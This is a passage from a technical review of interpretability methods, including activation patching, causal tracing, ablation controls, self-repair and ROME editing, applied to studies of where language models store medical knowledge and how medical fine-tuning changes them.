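If the difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run, the effect is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5. The copied state has restored half of the preference for "spinal" that the model lost in the corrupted run.

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions. Copying a clean state into the corrupted run, or denoising, tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying a corrupted state into the clean run, or noising, tests whether the clean state is necessary to keep it. The results can differ, depending on how the components work together:

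| How two components produce the answer | One clean state copied into the corrupted run | One corrupted state copied into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs both | The wrong answer remains | The model loses the right answer |
| Either one is enough | The right answer returns | The right answer remains |

Noising one component at a time misses redundant components, such as two layers that can each supply "spinal", while denoising finds both. If the answer needs two heads together, one to bring information about the term and another to bring "a disorder of the", noising finds them but denoising one at a time does not.

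Showing that a hidden state is sufficient to produce the answer is also limited evidence about its layer. Layer 20's hidden state, for example, includes contributions from all the layers below it. Copying only layer 20's own output, a₂₀ + m₂₀, is a stricter test, but that output may still depend on information from layer 3. Path patching can help because it lets a changed state affect only one chosen later component, which shows whether layer 3 affects the answer through layer 20 or by another route.

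The choice of corrupted prompt determines what patching can find. Because hydromyelia and cardiomyopathy are both medical conditions, patching between these prompts locates where the model processes the specific fact but reveals little about where it processes medical content in general. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation, new prompts and control patches of unrelated states. As a control, the researcher could copy a state from a sentence about another topic and check that this does not restore "spinal".

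### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of denoising that needs no second prompt. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". For the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings themselves. They then restored one clean hidden state at a time and recorded two quantities:

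total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

where P is the probability of the correct answer.

Over 1,000 facts, the total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the hidden state at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. At this token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. The researchers also restored hidden states while keeping the MLP outputs at the same token corrupted. This removed the effect of restoring states in the lowest layers but hardly reduced it in higher layers. The early states therefore seem to matter because MLP blocks in the middle layers process them, which fits the subject enrichment that Geva and colleagues found in the same model.

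Meng and colleagues conjecture that any of the middle MLP blocks could store a given fact equally well. If so, the peak at layer 15 marks a region of the model and not a layer with a special role. (Whether such a peak shows where to edit a fact is a separate question.)

#### Noise and replacement prompts

The sharp peak depends partly on the noise. Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, but instead of adding noise they replaced the subject with a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". The peak around layer 16 was no longer prominent. Across the settings they tried, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced subjects.

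Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts more than the information about the subject. In a different task, GPT-2 small has to supply the right name after sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain heads normally give "Mary" 0.58 of their attention. After the researchers added noise to the second "John", these heads split their attention between "Mary" (0.26) and the first "John" (0.21). With a replacement prompt, the heads attended as strongly as before, but to the other name. Replacement also gave the sharper peak in some arithmetic tasks. Zhang and Nanda do not dismiss results obtained with noise, but they recommend replacement whenever a matching prompt exists. For medical terms, one usually does.

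#### Single layers and windows

Restoring one MLP block often has little effect, so Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring blocks together. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still uses such windows for the same reason. Zhang and Nanda used noise to corrupt the input to GPT-2 XL, then compared the effect of restoring a window with the sum of the effects of restoring each of its layers separately. The peak for the window was 1.40 times the peak for the sum with three layers, 1.75 times with five and 1.59 times with ten. When they restored one layer at a time, the peak was fairly weak.

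Some of this difference may arise because several layers together do something that none can do alone. Patching a window also keeps corrupted information from entering between its layers, which single-layer patching cannot do. Either way, as with attention knockout, the result applies only to the window as a whole. Zhang and Nanda advise trying single layers first and using windows only if the effects are too small to see.

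### Testing positions as well as layers

An intervention at the wrong position can miss a layer's role. By the middle of the model, attention may have copied the information about hydromyelia from its last token, "elia", to later tokens, so ablating "elia" at that point would change nothing. Attention knockout can show at which layer information leaves a position, but it doesn't always show where the information goes.

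Punctuation marks are one possible destination. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Gemma-2 2B to answer questions about short sets of facts and rules, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They zeroed the hidden states of the full stops and question mark at a layer to test whether punctuation was necessary there, and zeroed all the other hidden states to test whether it was sufficient.

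| Model | Punctuation sufficient | Punctuation both necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Includes layers 7–11 | 5 of 12 layers |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | First and last layers | 1 of 24 layers |
| Gemma-2 2B | Layers 12, 15 and 17 | No layer |

In the later layers of GPT-2, the punctuation marks held everything the model needed to answer. A researcher who ablated only the content words there would have concluded that these layers had nothing to do with the facts. The same experiment in Gemma would have given a different result, so it isn't safe to assume that findings about positions in one model apply to another. Fine-tuning could explain some of the difference, because the researchers trained all of GPT-2's weights but used a lighter method, LoRA, for the other two models.

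At layer 4 of GPT-2, accuracy was high when only the question mark kept its hidden state, but low when the question mark and all the words kept theirs and only the full stops were set to zero. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark. Whatever the reason, a hidden state that is sufficient on its own may not be sufficient in a nearly normal run, which is the better guide to what the model does.

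### Scores that hide an effect

Accuracy changes only when the top answer changes. Ablation can cut the lead of "spinal" from 4 to 1 and leave accuracy at 100%. In Huang's tests, GPT-2 small answered 99.5% of the copying questions correctly, so a moderate loss of confidence could go unnoticed. It answered none of the arithmetic questions correctly, so its accuracy could not fall. The log probability of the correct answer still varied on both tasks.

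Probability has a different problem, because the same change in score can change it by very different amounts. Adding 2 to the score of "spinal" raises its probability from 0.2% to 1.5% if the word was unlikely before, but from 27% to 73% if it was already a strong candidate. Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda replaced a name in their sentences, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.03 on average, which left little room for any component to lower it further. Measuring probability therefore failed to detect one of two heads known to suppress the right name.

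The difference between two scores avoids both problems, and Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most, but it can produce a false positive. In the earlier example, the corrupted run had a difference of −2. A patch that broke the model and gave "spinal" and "heart" equal scores would raise the difference to 0, a normalised effect of 2/6, or 0.33, without restoring any information about the spine. Researchers can detect this by looking at the two scores separately, since a real restoration should raise the score for "spinal" and not only lower the score for "heart".

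### Compensation by later layers

Ablation can make an important layer look unimportant because later layers compensate for part of the loss. McGrath and colleagues studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family as it completed factual statements. In one example, they ablated the attention in layer 18, and the attention in layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer. They named this compensation the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks that normally lowered the score of the top answer also lowered it less after ablation. For most prompts and layers, ablation therefore reduced the answer's score by less than the layer's direct contribution, although one would expect it to reduce the score by at least that much.

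Heimersheim and Nanda cite about 70% compensation in that study. If layer 20 directly adds 1.5 to the lead of "spinal" and later layers replace 70% of that, ablating layer 20 lowers the lead by only 0.45.

Part of the compensation can be a side effect of normalisation. Removing a component's vector may shorten the final hidden state, and normalisation then scales up what remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that this could account for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average when the head contributed strongly. It also found that compensation varied greatly between texts.

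Ahmad and colleagues argue that later components do not react to damage at all. They looked for neurons and other directions that write words such as "true" and "false" in four models, and changed the one or two neurons in each model that mattered most for judging statements. Within the range of normal values, they fitted the contribution E of each later direction as a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

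Here λ is the dose, "own" is what the direction contributes at a dose of 0, and γ is its response to the changed neurons. With own = 1 and γ = −2, a direction contributes −1 in the intact model (a dose of 1), 1 at a dose of 0 and 3 at a dose of −1. This direction was already responding to the same signal in the intact model, where it worked against the answer, even though it looks like a backup that switches on after the damage. Of the 81 testable directions, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative.

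The lines also predicted results at doses the researchers had not used to fit them, which is good evidence against a switch. But the study covers only one true-or-false task and only directions with recognisable vocabulary. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation there, so the mechanism may well differ between tasks and components.

On either account, a large ablation effect is informative, but a small one is only weak evidence that the layer does nothing. Reporting the layer's direct contribution next to its ablation effect would show any suspicious gap between the two. If there is one, the researcher can ablate the layer together with the later layers whose contributions rise when it is ablated, or test it by denoising, which can find a component even when another could replace it.

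### Testing whether the effect is specific to a domain

None of these procedures shows by itself that a layer is medical. That requires the same intervention on medical texts and on matched general ones. Suppose a researcher has 100 questions of each kind, chosen so that the right answer leads by 4.0 on average in both groups, and removes layer 2:

| | Medical questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|
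| Intact model | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Layer 2 removed | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Removing the layer reduces the lead by 2.5 on both medical and general questions, so the interaction (the loss on medical questions minus the loss on general ones) is zero. The layer is necessary for the medical questions but not specific to them, though a study that tested only those might call it a medical layer. If removing layer 20 instead left a lead of 2.0 on medical questions and 3.7 on general ones, the losses would be 2.0 and 0.3 and the interaction 1.7. With a standard deviation of 1 in the losses, the standard error would be √(1/100 + 1/100), or 0.14, so chance could not plausibly explain the result.

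Starting both groups at the same lead matters because differences in accuracy can otherwise make a layer look specific to medicine when it isn't. If the medical questions started at 1 and the general ones at 4, lowering every lead by 2 would make many medical answers wrong but few general ones.

Any damage to the model might also hurt performance on medical questions more than on general ones. Ablating random components from the same layers controls for this. Suppose ablating five candidate heads in layer 20 lowers performance by 1.2 on medical questions and 0.2 on general ones, while ablating five random heads from that layer lowers it by 0.6 and 0.2. The interaction is 1.0 for the candidates and 0.4 for the random heads, so 0.6 is specific to the candidates. Repeating the random draw many times shows how often random heads produce an interaction as large as the candidates' interaction.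 A whole layer can't be compared with random components from the same layer, so neighbouring layers have to serve as the control.

#### What happened when Huang added the controls

Huang's study selected the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying examples and tested them on 100 new ones. Ablating one of them lowered the log probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average. As controls, 1,000 random sets of five heads gave an average drop of 0.029, and 1,000 sets from the same layers as the selected heads gave 0.051. None of the random sets had as large an effect as the selected heads, which indicates that these heads matter for copying.

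It is much less clear whether these five heads matter for copying in particular. Their effect on arithmetic was about two thirds as large as their effect on copying. The difference between the two effects (the interaction) was 0.139, which was not clearly larger than the interaction for random heads (p = 0.078). In a repeat with 500 examples per task, it shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where general damage is likely. In DistilGPT2, by contrast, the interaction was 0.492, clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.001).

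Arithmetic was a poor choice of comparison because GPT-2 could not do it. The log probabilities may mostly reflect how well the model predicts that some number will follow. A medical study should use general questions that the model can answer as the comparison. Huang also used only zero ablation, and acknowledges that some effects could come from putting the model in an unfamiliar state. Still, the study sets a sensible minimum for causal claims about heads. Researchers should check that the code removes the intended head, use a continuous score that can rise or fall, and run matched controls on examples that were not used to select the heads.

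#### Domain studies with part of the design

Keng and Sun's experiment on medical jargon included random controls but did not test the model on general questions. They removed the components that individually did best at choosing the right definition of a term from five options. After they removed 20 of these, accuracy fell to the chance level of 20%, while removing random components lowered it more gradually. On a second task, deciding whether a word counts as jargon, removing the top components did about as little damage as removing random ones. The definition task therefore depends on a small set of components. But a component that helps the model pick the letter of the right option would also rank high, and removing it would lower accuracy on multiple-choice questions about any subject. Running the same ablation on questions about history or geography would show whether the components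 are specific to medical jargon.

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports even larger effects. Removing the neurons that ranked highest for code reduced scores on two programming benchmarks to 0.4% or less in all six models, while removing the same number of low-ranked neurons lowered scores by at most five points. The programming tasks evidently need the high-ranked neurons, but the scores would be just as low if the ablation had broken the model entirely. Each set also included neurons shared with other domains, which makes general damage more likely.

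Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, come closest to the full design. They tested six models on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers and estimated every neuron's importance by attribution patching. This method multiplies the difference in a neuron's activation between the two prompts by the gradient of the answer's score to approximate activation patching without a separate run for each neuron. They then replaced the activations of the 0.1% of neurons most important for one task with those from the alternative prompts, and measured the loss of accuracy on all the other tasks.

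| Domain of the ablated neurons | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Selecting neurons on one task and testing them on another guards against effects that depend on a single dataset. The losses in other domains show that the ablation did not simply break the models. Mean and zero ablation gave similar results. Tasks within a domain share vocabulary, but the overlap in neurons remained informative after the researchers controlled for similarity of meaning.

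The important neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers, but the domains used largely different neurons within them. Language also relied on neurons in early layers. Removing one of the shared layers would probably harm several domains, so the interaction could be close to zero even though the layer contains highly specialised neurons. Han and colleagues did not test medicine or law. If models organise those fields in the same way, a researcher will have to ablate heads or neurons to find the specialisation.

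## Where studies of medical models locate domain knowledge

Two studies of Llama models point to different depths for medical knowledge. Marinescu and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.3 70B stores most of its medical knowledge in the first half of its layers. Keng and Sun find the strongest components of Llama 3.1 8B in the second half. The models may differ in where they store this knowledge, but the studies also measured different things.

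### A map of five models

At ICLR 2026, Marinescu and colleagues presented their maps of Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen-32B, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma3-27B and MedGemma-27B, a medical version of Gemma. They used four methods to score every layer for each topic.

- **Clustering:** They ran short sentences such as "A patient takes Atorvastatin" through the model and reduced each layer's hidden states to 30 dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar points close together. They then calculated silhouette scores for known groups, such as drugs from the same specialty. Ages form a line and not groups, so for these they measured how line-like the points were.
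- **Weight saliency:** They calculated how strongly the loss on the correct answer responds to small changes in a layer's weights.
- **Layer removal:** They removed one layer at a time and had GPT-4o grade the damage to the answer from 1 to 10.
- **Activation patching:** They copied the attention and MLP outputs of one layer at a time between two prompts with different answers.

For Llama 3.3 70B, whose layers run from 0 to 79, this gave the following map:

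| Topic | Layers |
|---|---|
| Age | 0–5 |
| Symptoms | 0–9 and 15–40 |
| Diseases | 0–5 or 27–37 |
| Drugs | 15–45 |
| Drug doses | 0–40, inconclusive |

#### The rules behind the intervals

For clustering, the map marks the part of the model where the smoothed score rises fastest, which the researchers find with a sliding three-layer window. For each of the other methods, it marks up to three runs of at least two layers whose smoothed scores exceed the 75th percentile.

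These rules mark some layers regardless of the data. About a quarter of the layers always lie above the 75th percentile, so the threshold selects about 20 of Llama's 80 layers. If removing any single layer did so little damage that GPT-4o's grades varied only between 1.0 and 1.2, the map would still mark the layers closest to 1.2. Smoothing makes neighbouring layers' scores more alike, so random fluctuations can easily produce runs of two or more marked layers. The clustering rule also always finds something, because the score always rises fastest somewhere. This matters for Llama 3.3 70B because it was one of the two models least affected by the removal of single layers.

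The methods would also agree on some layers by chance. If saliency, removal and patching each marked 20 of the 80 layers at random, at least two of them would agree on 12 or 13 layers on average. A more informative map would require a minimum effect size and compare each curve with one from non-medical prompts. Without that comparison, an interval such as 0–5 may only show that early layers matter for any text.

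#### Where the four methods disagree

The clustering result depends heavily on the rule for choosing layers. The map marks the layers where the groups separate fastest. Marking the layers where they are most distinct would have placed the result in the last third of the model, because Llama's silhouette score is highest at layer 58 for diseases, 63 for symptoms, 75 for drugs grouped by mechanism and 78 for drugs grouped by specialty. Even at those layers the groups overlap a lot, with scores of only 0.07 to 0.19.

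For drug doses, saliency and patching both point to the first half of Llama, but to different layers within it. The patching scores are also hard to interpret. A score of 1 means full restoration, but Llama's scores averaged 2.20 over all layers and peaked at 2.64 at layer 79, which is outside the range on the map. The scores may be this high because the model barely distinguished the two prompts, which differ only in whether a patient took 5 mg or 100 mg of a blood-pressure drug. If the clean and corrupted runs differ by only 0.5, a patch that shifts the result by 1.1 gets a score of 2.2.

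The methods also use different prompts, so they may disagree because they test different abilities:

| Method | Prompt about age | Prompt about diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | States a person's age | Names a patient's disease |
| Weight saliency | Asks for the age of legal adulthood | Lists symptoms and asks for the diagnosis |
| Layer removal | Asks how long people live | Lists symptoms and asks for the diagnosis |
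| Activation patching | Changes a patient's age from 5 to 75, and with it the likely cause of memory problems | Changes one symptom, and with it the diagnosis |

The clustering prompts state the disease, while the other three methods require the model to infer it. Agreement between the methods therefore supports their findings only when they test the same thing, and the age prompts share little besides the subject of age.

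The layer locations found in Llama don't generalise to all the other models either. In Qwen-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, most of the analyses locate domain knowledge in the second half of the layers.

### A general model and its medical variant

Keng and Sun compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general-purpose model, with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical text. In one task, the models had to choose the correct definition of a term such as "aorta" from five similar options. In the other, they had to decide whether a term in a hospital note was jargon that a layperson would probably not understand.

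| Task | Questions | Chance | Instruct | UltraMedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the definition | 1,495 | 20% | 76.1% | 74.1% |
| Recognising jargon | 2,990 | 50% | 58.8% | 53.1% |

The medical model, UltraMedical, did worse on both tasks, although the gap on definitions is small enough to be due to chance. On jargon recognition, 367 of the 368 questions that only UltraMedical got wrong were terms it labeled as jargon but the answer key did not.

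The low accuracy of both models may come partly from questionable labels in the answer key. README's experts had marked every term as hard for lay readers, but Keng and Sun's filter later relabelled some of them as non-jargon. When UltraMedical classifies "addiction" as jargon, for example, its answer counts as an error even though it agrees with README's experts.

#### The strongest components

To locate the knowledge, Keng and Sun calculated how much each of the 1,024 heads and 32 MLP blocks directly contributed to the scores of the answer letters. They also checked how often each component alone favoured the right letter. For definitions, the strong components in both models were in layers 17–31 (layers are numbered from 0 to 31). In Instruct, head 24 in layer 17 and head 3 in layer 26 each favoured the right letter 75.5% of the time, almost as often as the whole model. On jargon recognition,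 the strong components were more scattered, and the best one scored 61.3%, slightly higher than the whole model.

Components ranked similarly in the two models. A version of Kendall's tau that gives more weight to the top of the ranking was 0.72 for definitions and 0.59 for jargon recognition, although the models shared none of their top five components for jargon recognition.

#### Ablating the components

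Ablating the top 20 components reduced both models to chance on definitions. However, the comparison with random ablation probably exaggerates the importance of these components, because they include whole MLP blocks, which are much larger than attention heads. A random set of 20 would contain only about 0.6 MLP blocks on average.

Keng and Sun conclude that jargon recognition relies on many components together, because targeted ablation did about as little damage as random ablation. But before ablation, Instruct scored only 8.8 points above chance and UltraMedical only 3.1, so accuracy had little room to fall. The result is therefore weak evidence of how widely the models distribute this ability.

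Keng and Sun also ablated the other model's top components in each model. The results were close to those from ablating the model's own top components, except that UltraMedical got noticeably better at recognising jargon. This could happen if UltraMedical had been calling too many words jargon and the ablation merely weakened that tendency.

#### Reweighting the contributions

Next, Keng and Sun trained a weight for each component's direct contribution, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. UltraMedical's accuracy on jargon recognition rose from 53.1% to 56.1%, while Instruct's fell from 58.8% to 57.8%. Neither model gained a full percentage point on choosing definitions. In UltraMedical, the training reduced the weights of head 27 in layer 30 and the MLP block of layer 29 to almost zero. Both components do well at choosing definitions and push towards the answer "jargon" in the recognition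 task.

Keng and Sun conclude that medical fine-tuning amplified a bias that these components already had. This fits the one-sided errors, but simply adding a constant to the score for "not jargon" might work as well, since it would also reduce the number of words UltraMedical labels as jargon. If that also raised accuracy by three points, the reweighting would be little evidence about particular components.

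#### Components shared with materials science

Finally, they looked for components of Instruct that ranked in the top 50 for recognising both medical and materials-science jargon, but not in the top 50 for general yes-or-no reading questions. Nine did, compared with about two expected if the rankings were unrelated. The best was head 10 in layer 20, which scored 77% on materials science, 56% on medicine and 51% on the general questions.

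This suggests that some of the "medical" components respond to technical language in general. Term length could explain part of the result, because the materials-science terms can be several words long while the non-jargon controls are always single words. Using controls of matching length would test this.

### Why the two studies point to different depths

Keng and Sun's method favours late layers because it scores direct contributions, which leave out whatever an early MLP block adds at the term's own position. The task also favours late layers, since the model must compare the term with the five definitions before it can select a letter. Keng and Sun's ablations include indirect effects, but the targeted ones tested only components already chosen for their direct scores.

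The scores can also make a dispensable component look important. Head 1 in layer 31 alone favoured the right definition 74% of the time, but ablating it lowered Instruct's accuracy by only 0.2 points, no more than the largest drop from ablating any of ten random components. Ablating head 24 in layer 17 lowered accuracy by 6.5 points. Perhaps the later head mostly repeats an answer that earlier layers have written.

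#### Patching the same model

If the method explains the difference, patching Llama 3.1 8B should also point to early layers. Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026) patched this model in *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models*, using two-choice questions about drug groups. A clean prompt asks which of two compounds is a vasoconstrictor, and the corrupted prompt asks which is a bronchoconstrictor, which changes the right answer from A to B.

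In roughly the first ten layers, copying clean hidden states at the drug group's tokens restored the answer. This is partly inevitable because the two prompts differ only in the drug group, so restoring all of its tokens before the first layer would recreate the clean prompt. The early-layer effect therefore shows mainly that the information has not yet moved to other token positions.

A second experiment provides better evidence because it restored only MLP outputs, in windows of up to ten layers. Windows in layers 0–10 had positive effects at the drug group's tokens. The maximum effect at these tokens averaged 0.76, close to the 0.80 at the final token. Early MLP blocks therefore matter in the same model where Keng and Sun found late components, but a ten-layer window covers almost a third of the model, so the effect can't be traced to a single layer. Khwaja and colleagues found a similar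 pattern in OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model.

#### Two stages in one model

In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found early and late effects in the same experiment. They studied invented drug names with real endings, such as "dimicillin", which a model may treat as an antibiotic because of "-cillin". For the corrupted prompt, they replaced the ending with an invented one, as in "dimiglimto". They then copied one hidden state at a time from the clean run into the corrupted one.

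In both OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the hidden state at the end of the drug name had a strong effect in layers 2–10, and the hidden state at the end of the prompt did in later layers. Mo and colleagues suggest that the models first combine the name's ending with the rest of the name and later pass the result to the final position. This resembles the enrichment and extraction that Geva and colleagues found in GPT-2 and GPT-J. An analysis of direct contributions at the final position can detect only the later stage.

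The table compares the depths in these studies:

| Study | What it measured | Layers | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marinescu and colleagues | Map of drug knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B | 15–45 of 80 | 19–56% |
| Marinescu and colleagues | Most distinct clusters, same model | 58–78 of 80 | 73–98% |
| Keng and Sun | Direct contributions, Llama 3.1 8B | 17–31 of 32 | 53–97% |
| Khwaja and colleagues | MLP patching at the drug group, Llama 3.1 8B | 0–10 of 32 | 0–31% |
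| Mo and colleagues | Patching at the drug name, OLMo-3-7B | 2–10 of 32 | 6–31% |

The strongest clusters in the larger Llama are about as deep as the strongest components in the smaller one (second row), so the headline disagreement means little. Most of it comes from comparing a map of fast-rising and above-average scores with a list of components that write the answer.

#### Indirect effects, models and prompts

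Layer removal and patching can detect the contribution of early layers because they include indirect effects, but the early intervals on Marinescu and colleagues' map could also reflect general language processing. This objection applies less to Khwaja and colleagues' experiment because its two prompts are both about drugs and differ only in the drug group.

The models also differ. Marinescu and colleagues used the same methods on every model, yet their maps place domain knowledge in one half of Llama 3.3 70B and the opposite half of Qwen-32B. Differences in method can't explain that, though the threshold and the noisy scores might. The answer format probably matters as well. In a multiple-choice test, the model has to turn its choice into a letter, which many of the prompts used for the maps don't require. Keng and Sun suspect that a separate late stage formats the answer.

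The difference in method is the best-supported explanation, because patching showed early effects in the same model that Keng and Sun studied. But no study has used both methods on the same questions. Running the definition task with patching at the term's position would test this explanation directly.

### Whether fine-tuning moves knowledge or reweights it

Medical fine-tuning could relocate knowledge to different components, or reweight it by changing how much influence existing components have. Keng and Sun favour the second explanation because component rankings and the effects of ablation were similar in their two models, but they say their method cannot rule out a reorganisation of indirect effects. The study also lacks a version of Llama fine-tuned on non-medical text, which would show whether a correlation of 0.72 is typical of any fine-tuning.

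Marinescu and colleagues compared a second pair of models, Gemma3-27B and MedGemma-27B. Silhouette scores peaked at layer 12 for symptoms and layer 61 for diseases in both models. For drugs, one model peaked at layer 44 and the other at layer 45. We would expect such similar peaks if fine-tuning left the knowledge in place. However, the scores were close to zero or negative, so the medical groups were barely distinct in either model.

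Even if the best layer had changed, that would not have proved that domain knowledge had moved. In two medical versions of Llama 2 70B, disease clusters were most distinct at very different layers, layer 10 in Clinical Camel and layer 52 in Meditron-70B, but the scores were almost identical (0.15 and 0.16). When many layers score about the same, small fluctuations can shift the highest score to a distant layer.

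#### What changes in the weights

In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of medical versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5 with those of the models they were fine-tuned from. Their "tuning vector" is the fine-tuned weights minus the original weights. The cosine similarity between the two sets of weights was above 0.99 for all three models. A similarity of 0.9975, the value for Llama, still allows a tuning vector 7% as long as the original weight vector.

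To find out what the change does, they asked how much of it lies along directions that a weight matrix already uses for its output:

SSA = ‖UₖUₖᵀT‖² / ‖T‖²

Here T is the change in the matrix, and Uₖ contains the main output directions of the original matrix. The paper gives the formula without the squares, but its published values match the squared version. A value near 1 means fine-tuning amplified existing directions, and a value near 0 means it added new ones. In these models, the first step of the MLP block uses two matrices, gate and up, and the last step uses one, down.

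| Matrix | Medical Llama | Medical Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Attention: query | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Attention: key | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Attention: value | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Attention: output | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| MLP: gate | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| MLP: up | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| MLP: down | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Tanwar and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly amplifies existing directions in attention heads and adds new ones to MLP blocks, through the gate and up matrices. If they are right, medical training would add new directions to a model as well as reweighting existing ones.

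But the shapes of the matrices could produce the same pattern. In Llama 3 8B, the gate and up matrices turn 4,096 numbers into 14,336, so the output of each can vary in at most 4,096 independent directions. On average, at most 4,096/14,336 = 0.29 of a random change would lie along those directions, and the measured value is 0.28. For Qwen, the limit is 3,584/18,944 = 0.19, and the measured values are 0.20 and 0.21. The down matrix in Llama has only 4,096 output dimensions, and its output probably varies in nearly all of them, so almost any change would count as amplification. The medical results are therefore about what random changes would give. In the mathematics and code versions of Qwen, the gate and up matrices scored between 0.33 and 0.46, well above the random level, so the measure can detect amplification in these matrices.

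The paper's test of what the tuning vectors contribute has a similar problem. Subtracting the vector from the medical Llama lowered its average accuracy on medical benchmarks from 72% to 25%, but by definition the subtraction restores the original Llama, which scored 69% elsewhere in the paper. The prompt format probably explains the gap, because the researchers prompted the restored model as if it were the fine-tuned one, and it gave a valid answer only 55% of the time. Fine-tuning therefore added about 3 points on these benchmarks, and most of the 47-point drop had nothing to do with medical knowledge.

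Tanwar and colleagues also patched the original Llama 3 8B, its general instruction-tuned version and its medical version. Similar layers and positions mattered in all three. The two fine-tuned versions had an additional important region near the end of the prompt, which the researchers attribute to chat formatting. Patching includes indirect effects, which measures of direct contribution leave out, so the similarity is useful evidence against relocation of knowledge during fine-tuning. But the result comes from one pair of prompts that tested a factual statement, and a wider set of medical facts could give a different result.

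#### MLP training alone

In *Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models*, Tan, Xue and colleagues (2026) froze the attention layers of Gemma2-2b and trained only its MLP blocks on medical data. They then replaced each MLP block with a transcoder, a sparse substitute whose features are easier to interpret, and traced how the features led to a diagnosis. The original and fine-tuned models both used direct pattern matching and multi-step reasoning, but the fine-tuned model followed correct reasoning patterns more often.

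The experiment shows that changing MLP weights is enough to alter how a model reaches a diagnosis. We can't infer from it where ordinary fine-tuning would change the model, because Tan and colleagues excluded changes to attention from the start.

#### Changes in what the model is willing to say

Some effects of medical training may have little to do with stored knowledge. Mo and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with Meditron3, its medical variant, on 653 real drugs. They replaced the beginning or ending of each name to see which part each model relied on. When the models had to choose a drug's definition, Qwen relied mainly on the ending for 206 drugs and Meditron3 for 204. The complete name mattered most for 157 drugs in Qwen and 152 in Meditron3.

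In open-ended questions about treatment, however, Meditron3 treated almost any name as a real drug, including invented ones. For 474 of the 653 drugs, it did not reliably distinguish the real name from nonsense, compared with 258 for Qwen. UltraMedical similarly labeled too many words as jargon. Medical training seems to have made both models more likely to give a medical answer without changing much about how they identify terms.

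*MedProb* used probing to compare 14 pairs of general and medical models that answer questions about images. Medical training did not consistently make the right answer easier to decode from the hidden states.

None of these studies finds that medical fine-tuning moved knowledge to other layers, and most of their results fit reweighting better. Ho's finding that legal training barely changed attention to legal phrases is consistent with this, though it concerns attention rather than knowledge. But the studies mostly compared models that already performed about equally well, so fine-tuning may have added little new knowledge to locate. A better test would train a model on facts it demonstrably lacked, then use patching to compare where it processes those facts with where it processes facts it had already learned.

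## Whether a located layer is the right one to edit or fine-tune

Studies that locate a layer often recommend editing, fine-tuning or freezing it. Marinescu et al. and Sharma et al. both did so without testing the advice in a training run. Most of the relevant evidence comes from knowledge editing, which changes a single fact by rewriting a small part of the model's weights.

### How an edit replaces a fact

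Many of these experiments use ROME, an editing method that Meng and colleagues introduced together with causal tracing. ROME changes W₂, the second matrix of one MLP block. At the subject's last token, this matrix receives a vector k and writes W₂k to the residual stream. ROME searches for a vector v* that would make the model give the new answer if the block wrote it instead, then adds a matrix Δ to W₂ so that (W₂ + Δ)k = v*. Apart from a correction that protects other subjects, the change is

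Δ = (v* − W₂k)kᵀ/(kᵀk)

This calculation does not require the layer to have contributed to the old answer. A researcher can search for v* at any layer, and localisation only gives a reason to prefer a particular one.

### Tracing effects and edit success

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether that reason is a good one. They used GPT-J and 652 facts it completed correctly. For each fact, they measured how much of the lost probability causal tracing recovered at each layer, restoring MLP outputs in windows of five layers. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at one layer at a time and calculated

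rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

where P is the probability of the new answer. If an edit raises P from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

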